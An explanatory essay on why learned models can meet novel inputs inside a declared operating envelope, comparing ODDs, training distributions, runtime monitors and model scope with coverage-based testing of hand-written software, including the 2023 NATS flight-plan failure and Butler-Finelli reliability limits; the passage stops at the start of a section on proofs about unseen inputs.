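# Why a learned model can meet inputs that are new to it inside its declared operating envelope

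## Operating envelopes and learned models

An operating envelope is the set of conditions under which a system's makers declare that it may work. Engineers write envelopes for aircraft, ships, trains, farm robots and cars. They state the conditions, test the system under them, and keep it out of all others. This method has a long record with machines whose behaviour depends on a few physical quantities. Engineers now also apply it to systems that contain learned models, which are programs fitted to examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Some safety researchers argue that the method gives less assurance for these systems, because an input can meet every declared condition and still differ from all the training examples in a way that matters.

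### The flight envelope and the operational design domain

This use of the word "envelope" comes from aviation, where a flight envelope is the range of combinations of speed and altitude at which an aircraft can fly. On a chart with speed on the horizontal axis and altitude on the vertical, it is a closed region shaped roughly like an upside-down U. The left edge is the stall speed, below which the wings no longer produce enough lift to hold the aircraft level. The top is the altitude at which the air is so thin that the engines have no spare power for climbing. The right edge is the highest speed the aircraft can reach or withstand. Embry-Riddle's *Performance Envelopes*, a university textbook chapter, lists structural loads, flutter (a self-reinforcing vibration of the wings or tail) and, for supersonic aircraft, heating among the possible limits.

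A related chart plots airspeed against load factor, the multiple of the aircraft's weight that the wings must carry in a turn or a gust. The American rule for large airliners, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight maneuvering envelope*, requires the aircraft to meet the strength requirements at every point on and inside the chart's boundary. Test pilots often use "envelope" more narrowly, for the part of the design range they have already flown.

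The charts plot only a few quantities, which instruments measure in flight, and whether the wing holds depends on them. An engineer who has shown that a wing holds at one speed under a load of 2.5 times the aircraft's weight has good physical reasons to expect it to hold at a slightly lower speed and 2.3 times the weight. Flutter is harder to predict because it can set in abruptly as speed rises, so test crews approach it in small steps. Even so, they can tell from the instruments how close they are to the last point they tested.

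Engineers of automated vehicles adopted the idea under the name operational design domain, or ODD. The usual definition comes from *J3016* (2021), published by the engineering society SAE International, which also defines levels of driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (a system that can drive wherever a typically skilled human could). An ODD consists of the conditions in which "a given driving automation system or feature thereof is specifically designed to function". They may concern weather, place, time of day, and the traffic or road features that must be present or absent. SAE's examples include a driverless vehicle that works only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour, and a truck that carries parts by day from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, along one prescribed route. All the conditions must hold at the same time. If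 one permanently stops holding, a Level 4 system, which drives without a human on standby, must bring the vehicle to a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash.

Real entries can be much broader. In California, a manufacturer applying to the Department of Motor Vehicles for a permit to deploy driverless cars must identify their ODD, according to a letter from the state's public utilities commission about Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company (CPUC, 2026). In 2018 the department gave Waymo the state's first permit to test cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018) reported the terms. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) sets out the conditions under which the company now carries passengers.

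| Entry | Waymo's test permit, 2018 | Waymo's deployment ODD, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | City streets, rural roads, highways | All roadway types, with parking lots and driveways |
| Speed | Limits of 65 mph | All speed limits |
| Weather | Fog and light rain | All rain, fog and other conditions, except widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Hours | Day and night | Day and night |
| Area | A mapped area | A larger service area, also fixed by a map |

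One column describes a test permit and the other a commercial service, so they are not strictly comparable, but the entries clearly came to exclude less as the service grew. "All speed limits" excludes nothing, so it doesn't help a test engineer decide what to test. Waymo also keeps narrower limits, which it adjusts by time of day, weather or road feature, and it validates the system in each new area before removing the driver.

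Regulators elsewhere are also adopting the operational design domain (ODD). In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's March analysis of the draft, identifies defining the ODD as one of the draft's main requirements.

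The rest of the safety argument depends on the ODD. Hawkins writes in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from a University of York programme on autonomous systems, that a developer has to show that the vehicle drives safely inside the declared conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A developer who cannot show safety inside the conditions has to tighten them. If low sunlight blinds the cameras, for instance, lighting belongs in the ODD. Developers also use the ODD to choose tests, simulations and training data, so a condition missing from it can be missing from all of them. Hawkins points to published lists that help, including one that divides atmospheric conditions into temperature, visibility, wind, clouds, precipitation and other obscuration, but he grants that none guarantees completeness. Adding detail makes an ODD more precise, but too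 much makes it too large to use.

SAE claims little for the ODD as evidence. Its document defining the term classifies systems by what their makers intend and expressly does not judge how well they perform. It even gives an example of a system that cannot cope with a situation inside its ODD, in which a Level 4 vehicle meets unannounced roadworks and fails to find a way round them until a remote helper supplies a new path.

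### Learned models and the training distribution

The software that turns a driverless car's camera images into a list of pedestrians, lanes and signs is usually a deep neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers use examples to set the parameters, rather than choosing them by hand. The examples might be street images in which people have marked every pedestrian. Engineers run each image through the network, measure how far the output is from the right answer, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this until the errors on the examples are small.

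In symbols, let f be the model, θ its parameters, x an input, y the right answer and L a measure of error. Training searches for values of θ that make the average error over n examples small:

(1/n) × [ L(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ) ]

Engineers care about a different average, taken over all the inputs the model will receive in use. A model generalizes if it does well on inputs outside its training examples. To estimate how well it generalizes, engineers keep some examples out of training and measure the model's error on them.

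The estimate depends on the assumption that the held-out examples and the later inputs are drawn independently from the same source, with the same frequencies. The training distribution describes how often different inputs occur in the process that produced the training data. If a company records its data in a desert city in summer, bright sun is common in that distribution and wet roads are rare. An input from the training distribution is in-distribution, and one from some other process is out-of-distribution.

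Abrecht, Hirsch and two colleagues at Bosch identify leaks between the training and held-out sets as one reason the assumption fails in driving (*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, 2024). Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so if some go into the training set and others into the held-out set, the measured error is too low. The makers of Cityscapes, a public collection of street images, guard against this by putting all the images from each city into the same set.

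A model can also meet new inputs because the world changes after its training data is collected. Electric scooters arrived on city streets after engineers had assembled many of their datasets, and Abrecht and colleagues expect a detector trained on such data to generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian. The arrival of scooters doesn't change any entry in a typical ODD, such as the street, the weather or the speed limit. The rider is therefore inside the envelope but is still a novel input, meaning one that differs from the training data in a way that matters to the rule the model learned.

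Rare cases cause difficulty even when conditions do not change. Suppose a held-out set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 20 of them in wheelchairs, and a detector finds everyone except those 20. It scores 99.8 per cent overall but misses every wheelchair user, although all 20 are in-distribution and inside the envelope. Abrecht and colleagues warn for this reason against judging a safety-critical model by its average. They suggest separate test sets for the cases that matter most, though these can cover only the cases that somebody has thought of.

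### How much one entry covers

People write envelopes in a few human concepts, such as "daylight, light rain, under 45 mph", which a safety engineer, a regulator and a passenger would all understand in much the same way. The model receives only numbers. A modest colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of 921,600 numbers. If each can take 256 values, the number of possible images has more than two million digits. Nearly all of those images are meaningless speckle, but there are still far too many that a camera could record on a lit, rainy street to list, let alone test.

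Abrecht and colleagues make the same point by separating the distribution of conditions as people describe them, such as weather, road features and kinds of traffic participant, from the distribution of sensor data, such as pixels or laser scanner points. Engineers design the vehicle around the described conditions but train the network on the sensor data. They argue that the sensor data cannot be specified in full because the possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite. An ODD can therefore be only a coarse description, and it should be used to guide data collection, in the hope that varied recordings from real roads will include the details that nobody wrote down.

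A learned model's operating envelope differs from a flight envelope in structure as well as size. Physics gives engineers good reason to expect a wing to behave at an airspeed between two tested ones much as it did at those two. Averaging two tested street photographs pixel by pixel, however, produces a double exposure that no camera on the road will ever record. The photographs that matter, of other streets and other people, have no such simple relation to the tested ones. To say that they lie "between" the tested ones, an engineer needs a measure of similarity that matches the rule the network learned, and training does not supply one in readable form.

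### The strong and the weak form of the claim

Two claims about learned models start from these facts, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for the other.

The strong form of the claim is that declaring an envelope and testing a learned model inside it gives only an illusion of coverage. On this view, engineers can test in daylight, in rain and at each speed range and still have no good reason to expect correct outputs on inputs they did not test. A proof that some learned model behaves correctly on every input in its envelope would refute this as a claim about all learned models, though its defenders could narrow it to models with inputs as large as camera images. Test results that reliably predict a model's later error rate inside the same envelope would be stronger evidence against the claim, because coverage is meant to support such predictions. A long and good safety record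 on public roads would be less direct evidence, because the record may be due to miles driven, frequent retraining, cautious fallback behaviour or remote helpers, and owe little to the declared envelope.

The weak form of the claim is that an envelope gives less assurance for a learned model than for hand-written software, because engineers can read hand-written code and choose tests for each branch of it. Abrecht and colleagues give good support for this version but do not go nearly as far as the strong one. They write that there will always be a gap between the data that engineers sample and the ODD. They propose to analyse and reduce that gap with targeted data, monitoring in the field and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptably small. This approach assumes that testing inside an envelope has some value.

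Abrecht and colleagues also give the best reason to doubt the weak form. They sort fourteen safety concerns into four groups. One group, which includes the coarseness of the ODD and incomplete coverage of an open world, applies to any component of an automated vehicle, learned or not. Hand-written software also has to handle scooters and unfamiliar road signs, so these concerns alone would not make learned models worse off. The weak form therefore has to rest on the groups they regard as specific to deep learning, which are flaws in the data and properties of the network itself. Those properties include large changes in output after small changes in input, and features that emerge in training and that people mostly cannot interpret. It would count against the weak form if hand-written software failed just as unpredictably on untested inputs inside its envelope, or if engineers had methods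 to examine a trained network about as well as they can examine code.

A direct comparison is hard because few tasks have both a good learned solution and a good hand-written one. Engineers turn to neural networks largely for problems that nobody has managed to specify in rules, such as recognizing a pedestrian. The weak form is therefore a claim about assurance, meaning the grounds developers have for predicting behaviour, and not about performance. A learned detector may miss far fewer pedestrians than any hand-written one and still support the claim, if its developers are less able to predict which pedestrians it will miss.

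## What an envelope guarantees for hand-written software

The weak form of the claim compares learned models with hand-written software, so it depends on how much assurance engineers get from testing hand-written software inside an envelope. A small invented program can illustrate their method.

### A speed limiter with two thresholds

For example, a limiter program in a delivery van receives the van's speed and sets the motor's power. The van cannot exceed 80 km/h and its speedometer reports in steps of 0.1 km/h, so the program's operating envelope is every reading from 0.0 to 80.0, or 801 possible inputs. The engineers write numbered requirements, divide the inputs into classes (groups that the program should treat alike), and pick tests at the edges of each class.

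| Requirement | Speed reading (km/h) | Action | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 to 44.9 | Leave the power alone | 0.0 and 44.9 |
| 2 | 45.0 to 49.9 | Halve the power | 45.0 and 49.9 |
| 3 | 50.0 to 80.0 | Cut the power | 50.0 and 80.0 |

The programmer turns this into three branches: if the speed is 50 or more, cut the power; otherwise, if it is 45 or more, halve it; otherwise leave it alone. Testers favour the edges because programmers often make mistakes there. One who types "more than 45" instead of "45 or more" gets every reading right except 45.0, so a test at 47.0 would miss the error. The engineers also trace each requirement to the lines of code that carry it out, and each line back to a requirement, to find missing functions and code that does something nobody asked for.

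Six tests now stand in for 801 inputs because anyone can read the code and see that readings of 12.3 and 31.7 take the same branch, and that nothing on that branch uses the speed again. The tests alone would not be enough. If the programmer replaced the plain halving with a smoother formula that divides by the speed minus 47, the program would fail at exactly 47.0. The tests at 45.0 and 49.9 would both miss the failure, but a reader would notice the division.

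Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, recall that one such fault disabled the warship USS Yorktown when a zero in a database field caused a division by zero that crashed the ship's network. They describe the idea that software treats all inputs in a class alike as an assumption, which is often reasonable if the testers have drawn the classes well. Engineers can check that assumption line by line in hand-written code.

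Reading the code can also show where an envelope has to end. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed because it reached a higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4, and a numerical conversion in the software could not handle the larger value. The limit was visible in the code, but the engineers reused the software in a new envelope without checking it against the higher velocity.

### Structural coverage

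Aviation authorities in America and Europe accept the DO-178C standard as the way to show that airborne software is fit for use. Besides tests drawn from requirements, it requires engineers to measure how much of the code's structure those tests exercise, which is called structural coverage. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that statistical quality control works well for physical devices but not for software, and that engineers take a serious risk when they judge a program's quality without testing every possible input. They therefore rely on structural coverage as one measure of how complete their testing was.

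The strictest kind, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), is required only for level A software, whose failure could cause the loss of the aircraft. The tutorial describes this rule in DO-178B, the standard's previous edition, and DO-178C kept it. A decision is a point where the program chooses between branches, and a condition is one of the true-or-false statements that the choice depends on. MC/DC requires tests which show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision by itself.

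Suppose requirement 3 now tells the limiter to cut the power if the speed is 50 or more or a door is open, and a programmer writes "and" instead of "or". Two tests, one at high speed with the door open and one at low speed with the door shut, exercise both outcomes of the decision, and the faulty program passes both. MC/DC also requires a test in which only the speed condition is true and one in which only the door condition is true, and the faulty program fails both. According to the tool vendor LDRA, MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for n conditions, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. For six conditions, that is 7 tests instead of 64. Even so, *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, reports a survey in which many developers thought MC/DC was difficult to achieve and exorbitantly expensive.

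Structural coverage cannot detect missing code. If the programmer forgets to check the door, the decision has only one condition, and two tests with the door shut achieve full MC/DC. Only a test written from the requirement, with the door open, reveals the omission.

Structural coverage is not a useful measure for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage. This is one reason aviation authorities are drawing up a separate process for learned components.

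### How many conditions it takes to trigger a fault

MC/DC deals with one decision at a time, but some faults appear only when several inputs take particular values together. A device with 20 inputs of 10 possible values each has 10²⁰ combinations, and most projects have the budget for only a few hundred tests. Kuhn, of the American standards agency NIST, and his colleagues therefore looked at recorded failures to find how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each one.

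The medical-device records covered 15 years of recalls. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, 109 had enough detail to count the conditions that triggered the fault. Testing every pair of settings could have detected 97 per cent of these faults, and the other three needed three or four conditions. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the example of a device that failed if its altitude adjustment was 0 metres and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres a minute. In the bug reports of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of the failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn and colleagues added 329 error reports from a data system under development at NASA, and again found no failure that needed more than a few conditions.

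If no fault needs more than, say, four conditions, then tests that cover every combination of values for any four inputs are as good as testing every possible input. This takes far fewer tests than it might seem, because one test with 20 inputs covers 4,845 groups of four inputs at once. The 20-input device has 48,450,000 such combinations of values, but Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests would cover them all. Test engineers have since applied the method to simulated driving.

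Engineers can also use the code to check how they divided the inputs. Let M be the share of input combinations that the tests cover and B the smallest share that triggers any one branch. Every branch runs at least once if

M + B > 1

because the covered combinations and those that trigger the branch then have to overlap. In the limiter's decision about speed and door, the program leaves the power on in only one of the four settings, so B is 1/4, and tests that cover more than three quarters of the settings cannot miss that branch. NIST draws a practical conclusion: if tests cover all the combinations of the chosen classes and some branch still never runs, the engineers have drawn the classes wrongly. With hand-written code the branches are thus an independent check on the declared input classes.

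The studies are good evidence that simple combinations cause most software failures, but weaker evidence that complex ones almost never do. More than two thirds of the device recalls lacked the detail needed for the count, and NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* describes the data as "certainly not conclusive". A fault that needs eight conditions would also rarely appear, so few people would report it. Kuhn and colleagues add that the method suits programs whose variables take few values and whose behaviour does not depend on long sequences of events. The method also covers only the factors that somebody has listed.

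### The air traffic control failure of 28 August 2023

A flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris Orly was a hard test of the whole method. NATS, which runs air traffic control in UK airspace, uses a program to extract the British part of each flight plan for its controllers. According to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel wrote for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, the plan complied fully with the international rules.

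A plan describes a route as a list of waypoints, which are named points with short codes. The codes are not unique, and the panel cites an estimate that more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another. The route passed two waypoints coded DVL, Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in northern France. The airline's list included Devil's Lake but not Deauville. Eurocontrol, the body that distributes plans to European states, then added Deauville and other waypoints, as it routinely does.

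The British program found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and began looking for the exit. It rejected the first two candidates because they did not appear in the airline's original list. The third was Deauville, whose code, DVL, did appear in the list but meant Devil's Lake there, so the program accepted it. The flight now seemed to leave British airspace long before it entered. The program raised a critical error and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, to keep corrupt data away from controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same code and disconnected too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds.

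Staff then had to enter plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 or so in busy periods. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. The program had already processed over 15 million plans successfully. NATS and its supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that nobody could reasonably have found the fault before the program went into service, because the circumstances were unique.

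The panel was less forgiving, with good reason, because NATS's design document had required the program to handle duplicate waypoints. The supplier's programmers found the task more complex than expected and left that logic out, and neither company's tests caught the omission. It is the same kind of omission as the forgotten door in the speed limiter. Structural coverage could not have exposed it, but a test written from the requirement could have, given a suitable route. Such a route was unusual. NATS listed four conditions that all had to hold, including that the second DVL was near the exit from UK airspace and that the true exit point was missing from the airline's list. NATS's own investigation report has a section on six attributes. Both counts are within the range that Kuhn and colleagues found, though the number depends on how one splits the conditions.

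An addendum to the review makes the failure look even more avoidable. In June 2024 NATS tested the original 2018 version of the program and found that it would not have failed. That version also lacked the duplicate-waypoint logic, but a separate check would have detected the nonsensical result, passed the plan to staff and let the program continue. The supplier dropped the check when it rewrote much of the program in 2021. NATS hadn't known that the check existed, and considered analyzing the supplier's code to be outside its responsibilities. The CAA had not audited the change because it thought significant new safety risks were unlikely.

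Like a learned model, hand-written software can fail on an untested input that meets every declared condition, as it did here. The engineers could, however, identify the missing logic afterwards, add it and explain why the repair would work for other flights with duplicate codes.

### Failure rates that testing cannot show

Fifteen million successes sound like strong evidence. In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how little such a record can establish. They took a common target for life-critical systems, a probability of failure of one in a billion over a 10-hour flight. If failures come at a constant rate, the mean time to failure for such a system is

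10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

or about 1.14 million years. That is roughly how long a tester would have to run one copy to see a single failure. Ten copies would need 114,000 years and 10,000 copies 114 years, and one failure is still too few for a reliable estimate.

Butler and Finelli considered two ways around this problem. One is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. In an earlier experiment on six programs, the trend for one of them implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. The other is to have separate teams each write a version of the program and to use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions fail independently, each once in a million runs, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs.

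The weak point is the assumption that versions fail independently, because different programmers can make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing also could not confirm independence at the very low failure rates that matter. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure.

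The argument has exceptions. By Butler and Finelli's own figures, a system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, could meet the same target after about 16 days of testing. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so in every case is unlikely to be practical. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability engineers can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

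The flight plan program's record supports a modest level of reliability. If each plan had the same small, independent chance of causing a failure, 15 million successes in a row would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate higher than about one in 5 million. At 800 plans an hour, that still allows a failure about every 260 days. Even this figure overstates the evidence, because a 2021 rewrite changed the program partway through the record.

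Butler and Finelli's arithmetic uses only a program's inputs and outputs, so it limits learned models and hand-written programs equally. Once an envelope is declared, only test hours under the declared conditions count, but engineers need just as many of them. The advantage of hand-written software is that engineers can read it to check that a class is uniform and that every requirement has code behind it. These checks don't give them a failure rate, but they do give them reasons to trust a test result beyond the input they tested. This benefit depends on somebody reading the code. The check that would have kept the system running on 28 August 2023 was in the 2018 code, but NATS learned of it only ten months after the failure.

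## The envelope, the training data and the inputs a model gets right

A programmer who sorts speed readings into three classes can check in the code that the program treats every reading in a class alike. A trained network has no such classes to check in its parameters, so safety researchers instead compare the inputs that satisfy the operating envelope with those that resemble the training data and those the model gets right. The case against relying on envelopes for learned models is based on the ways these sets can differ.

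### Three regions of input space

Input space is the set of everything a model could receive, which for a camera-based model means every possible image. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three regions of this space. The first contains every input that complies with the declared ODD. Engineers can check whether an image complies by measuring its brightness, for example, or by consulting other sensors, such as those that record an aircraft's position. The second is the in-distribution region, which contains the inputs that the process behind the training data could have produced. The third is the model scope, which contains the inputs the model gets right.

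Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, had earlier defined the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which its answer is right:

D = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

Here Ω(x) is the right answer for the input x. Each model has its own scope, so retraining the same network on the same task will probably change it. Nobody can map the scope in full, as Dario and colleagues acknowledge, because that would take both the model's answer and the right answer for every possible input. Engineers know whether an input is in scope only if they have compared the two answers for it. The scope may not include all the training data. One network that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on.

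*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) offers an alternative definition, in which an input is in scope if it activates the internal features on which the model's predictions have been shown to depend. Engineers could check this during a flight without knowing the right answer. But the model might still give a wrong answer when those features are active, so this definition is easier to check and guarantees less.

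In principle the envelope and the in-distribution region are independent. Dario and colleagues draw the in-distribution region inside the envelope because safety authorities recommend that developers collect training data to represent an ODD they have already specified. In practice the data may not match the ODD so closely. In their runway-detection experiment, only 64 per cent of the training images in a public collection met the ODD's limits on the aircraft's position and attitude. They also draw the model scope inside the envelope because the system should never pass the model inputs from outside it, although the model may well work beyond the envelope.

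They derive three threats from the overlaps, where a threat is a kind of input that could make the model fail. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a survey from the University of York, uses a similar diagram and illustrates it with a traffic-sign detector for the European market.

| Threat | Inside the envelope? | Resembles the training data? | Traffic-sign example |
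|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope violation | No | Either | A Chinese sign |
| Unfamiliar input inside the envelope | Yes | No | A rare European sign, found in few training images |
| Error on a familiar input | Yes | Yes | A sign the detector failed to learn because engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score |

A threat does not always cause harm. Abrecht and colleagues imagine a detector that meets an unfamiliar sign ordering drivers to stop. If it mistakes the sign for another that also means "stop", the car still behaves safely.

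A check of the declared conditions can catch only conditions outside the envelope, so the broader the envelope, the less the check can catch. Hodge and colleagues note that for a Level 5 vehicle the ODD is the whole world. Nothing can fall outside that envelope, so every error the vehicle makes is on an input that its envelope allows.

The other two threats are harder to tell apart. The rare European sign appears in the training images, so strictly it is in-distribution, like the wheelchair users the pedestrian detector missed. But Hodge and colleagues place it outside the region the model covers, because a few images may be too few to learn from. This classification affects the remedy more than the risk. Engineers should collect more images if the fault lies in the data, but more images may not help if it lies in the training.

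Guérin and colleagues show that the boundary of the in-distribution region is partly a matter of judgement. They brightened the test images of a network that sorts small pictures into classes such as cat, truck and ship. The network classified 93.7 per cent of the original images correctly, 80.4 per cent at twice the brightness factor, 55.2 per cent at three times and 37.9 per cent at four. There is no clear step at which the images stop being in-distribution. The paper also cites a mathematical result that almost no image in a held-out set is a weighted average of training images. This geometric criterion therefore does not give a usable boundary either, and only the training images are unambiguously in-distribution.

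They then asked how much a perfect boundary would help. They knew which test images came from outside the training distribution, so they could simulate a filter that rejected exactly those images. Even where the outside images showed only objects for which the network had no label, the filter typically let through more than 7 per cent of the network's errors, all of them on images from inside the training distribution. So an engineer who could verify that an input was inside the envelope and resembled the training data would still not know whether the model had got it right.

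### A takeoff that two parameters did not exclude

Some unfamiliar inputs are ones the vehicle ought to handle, such as the scooter rider whom an old detector classifies as a pedestrian, while others ought to have been excluded from the envelope. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) calls the second kind "novelty". These are data that lie inside an operational design domain (ODD) according to its parameters, but would have fallen outside if engineers had described it correctly with at least one more parameter. The definition feeds into a standard that SAE and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, are preparing for aircraft systems with learned components. The page for EUROCAE's responsible working group, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, due for publication at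 the end of 2026.

Their example is a learned component that works during takeoff. Its envelope has two parameters, altitude (from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it) and Mach number, which is airspeed divided by the speed of sound (from 0 to 0.4). The engineers have too little takeoff data from below sea level, so they restrict the model itself to altitudes of zero and above. The method works well here because they noticed the gap in the data.

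The engineers set limits on Mach number and altitude but did not specify the air temperature. They had either ignored temperature or implicitly assumed that the aircraft would operate in the environment where they collected the training data. When the model receives a point at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet, well inside both limits, it gives a response that would suit Mach 0.225 at the same altitude. Kaakai and colleagues explain that warmer air lowers an aircraft's Mach number, so the model can receive a value that looks ordinary but is invalid for the conditions.

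The figures in the example are illustrative, and a real error from this cause would be much smaller, although the logic is the same. The speed of sound rises with the square root of absolute temperature, and standard air at 14,000 feet is at about −13 °C. If an aircraft keeps the same airspeed in air 30 degrees warmer, its Mach number falls from 0.3 to about 0.284. A fall to 0.225 would require air at about 190 °C.

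Kaakai and colleagues argue that a monitor may be unable to detect such data in operation, because if it could, the engineers would already have made the relevant feature a parameter and the data would no longer count as novelty. This holds only if engineers include everything they can measure. Airliners routinely measure outside air temperature, so the engineers in the example could have included it but did not.

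A monitor that checks only the declared parameters must accept the takeoff point, because the point satisfies all of them. If the model also receives only altitude and Mach number, comparing the input with the training data may not help either, since the same pair of values could have appeared there many times in cooler air. Kaakai and colleagues still allow for monitoring the effects. If the wrong response falls outside the permitted range, the system can reject it and switch to a fallback.

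### Whether engineers can keep adding parameters

The obvious fix is to add air temperature to the envelope and to the model's inputs. Kaakai and colleagues expect engineers to discover missing parameters during testing, when they validate the ODD, or from records of aircraft in service, and then to add them to the description. For a component with a few numerical inputs, the description could plausibly become nearly complete. Engineers can use physics to identify candidate parameters, such as temperature, pressure, wind and weight, and can measure most of them with instruments.

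Abrecht and colleagues regard a complete list of what can vary in a camera's input as practically impossible. They take a single intersection as their example. Software that plans the car's path needs a description of the lanes, traffic lights and road users. Software that recognizes objects in video also needs the illumination, the weather, and the colour and texture of everything in view.

Each new parameter also multiplies the combinations to test, so engineers are under pressure to use fewer parameters. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) recommends grouping parameters that describe similar conditions, for instance by merging precipitation type and intensity into one. This is sensible if the model responds to the merged conditions in much the same way, but engineers have to establish that for their own network.

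Learned models add a difficulty of their own, because the parameters that matter depend on the rule the model has learned as well as on the world. Abrecht and colleagues warn that two networks with the same measured performance can have completely different weaknesses, none of them obvious. The colour of a pedestrian's coat might make no difference to one detector but determine whether its successor detects the pedestrian, so a list of parameters that was long enough for the first could be too short for the second. Engineers would have to recheck the list after every retraining.

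They could instead define the envelope by the training data and admit only inputs that resemble it. Someone would then have to choose how much resemblance is enough, as with the brightened pictures.

Adding parameters therefore narrows the gap but may not close it when the inputs are images. This is a good reason not to treat a satisfied envelope as proof of correct behaviour. It supports the strong form of the claim much less, because it does not show how often a system in use meets an input in the gap or how often the model then fails.

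### The same gap in hand-written code

Much of this analysis applies to any software. The British flight-planning program, for instance, had a scope smaller than its envelope. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, and that conventional testing, too, must cover all the essential ones.

Even the takeoff example does not distinguish learned models from hand-written programs. Suppose the right response at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet is different in cold air and in warm air. Any program, learned or hand-written, that receives only altitude and Mach number must give the same response in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. Kaakai and colleagues also describe a scaling error that turns 20,000 feet into 2,000 and makes an impossible takeoff look ordinary. A hand-written program would be just as vulnerable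 to that error.

The difference is in how engineers can find the fault. A programmer who writes a takeoff formula has to choose its variables, so a reviewer who knows that temperature matters can see that it is missing. In the learned version, nobody wrote the assumption down, because it comes from the lack of hot days in the training data. According to the slides for SAE International and EUROCAE's draft standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), engineers can trace source code to functional requirements but cannot directly trace the low-level design that a machine has developed.

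The absence of readable requirements also changes the evidence that regulators want. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that the guidelines for airborne software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely on a rigorous development process instead. He expects regulators to set numerical targets for learned components. A trained model that no longer changes always gives the same answer to the same input, so its errors are not random, but the arrival of inputs is. Pai defines the probability of failure as

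Σ P(x) × e(x)

summed over all inputs x, where P(x) is the probability that x occurs, and e(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. In other words, it is the share of inputs in use that fall outside the model scope.

The formula shows why a list of permitted conditions cannot settle the matter. Imagine a sign detector that gets 0.1 per cent of familiar signs wrong and 20 per cent of unfamiliar ones, and suppose that 1 per cent of the signs it meets inside its envelope are unfamiliar. Its error rate is

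0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2 ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3 per cent, and the unfamiliar signs account for two thirds of the errors. If a change of route raises their share to 5 per cent, the error rate rises to about 1.1 per cent, although every condition in the envelope still holds. A held-out set of familiar signs would show 0.1 per cent in both cases.

To predict the rate, engineers need to know which kinds of input the envelope permits and how often each kind occurs. Aviation guidance therefore calls for data that are both complete and representative. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) explains that complete data span the ODD's combinations and representative data follow the distribution the ODD prescribes. The ODD can prescribe a distribution only if it includes frequencies, and an entry such as "all speed limits" contains none.

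## What can be proved about inputs not yet seen

Nobody can collect an example of every input that an operating envelope permits, but mathematicians have worked out how much one can learn from a sample about the inputs missing from it. For some small networks, engineers can check every permitted input at once, without sampling.

### How many pictures there are

Many image classifiers receive small colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Each picture consists of 150,528 values, and the number of possible pictures has 362,508 digits.

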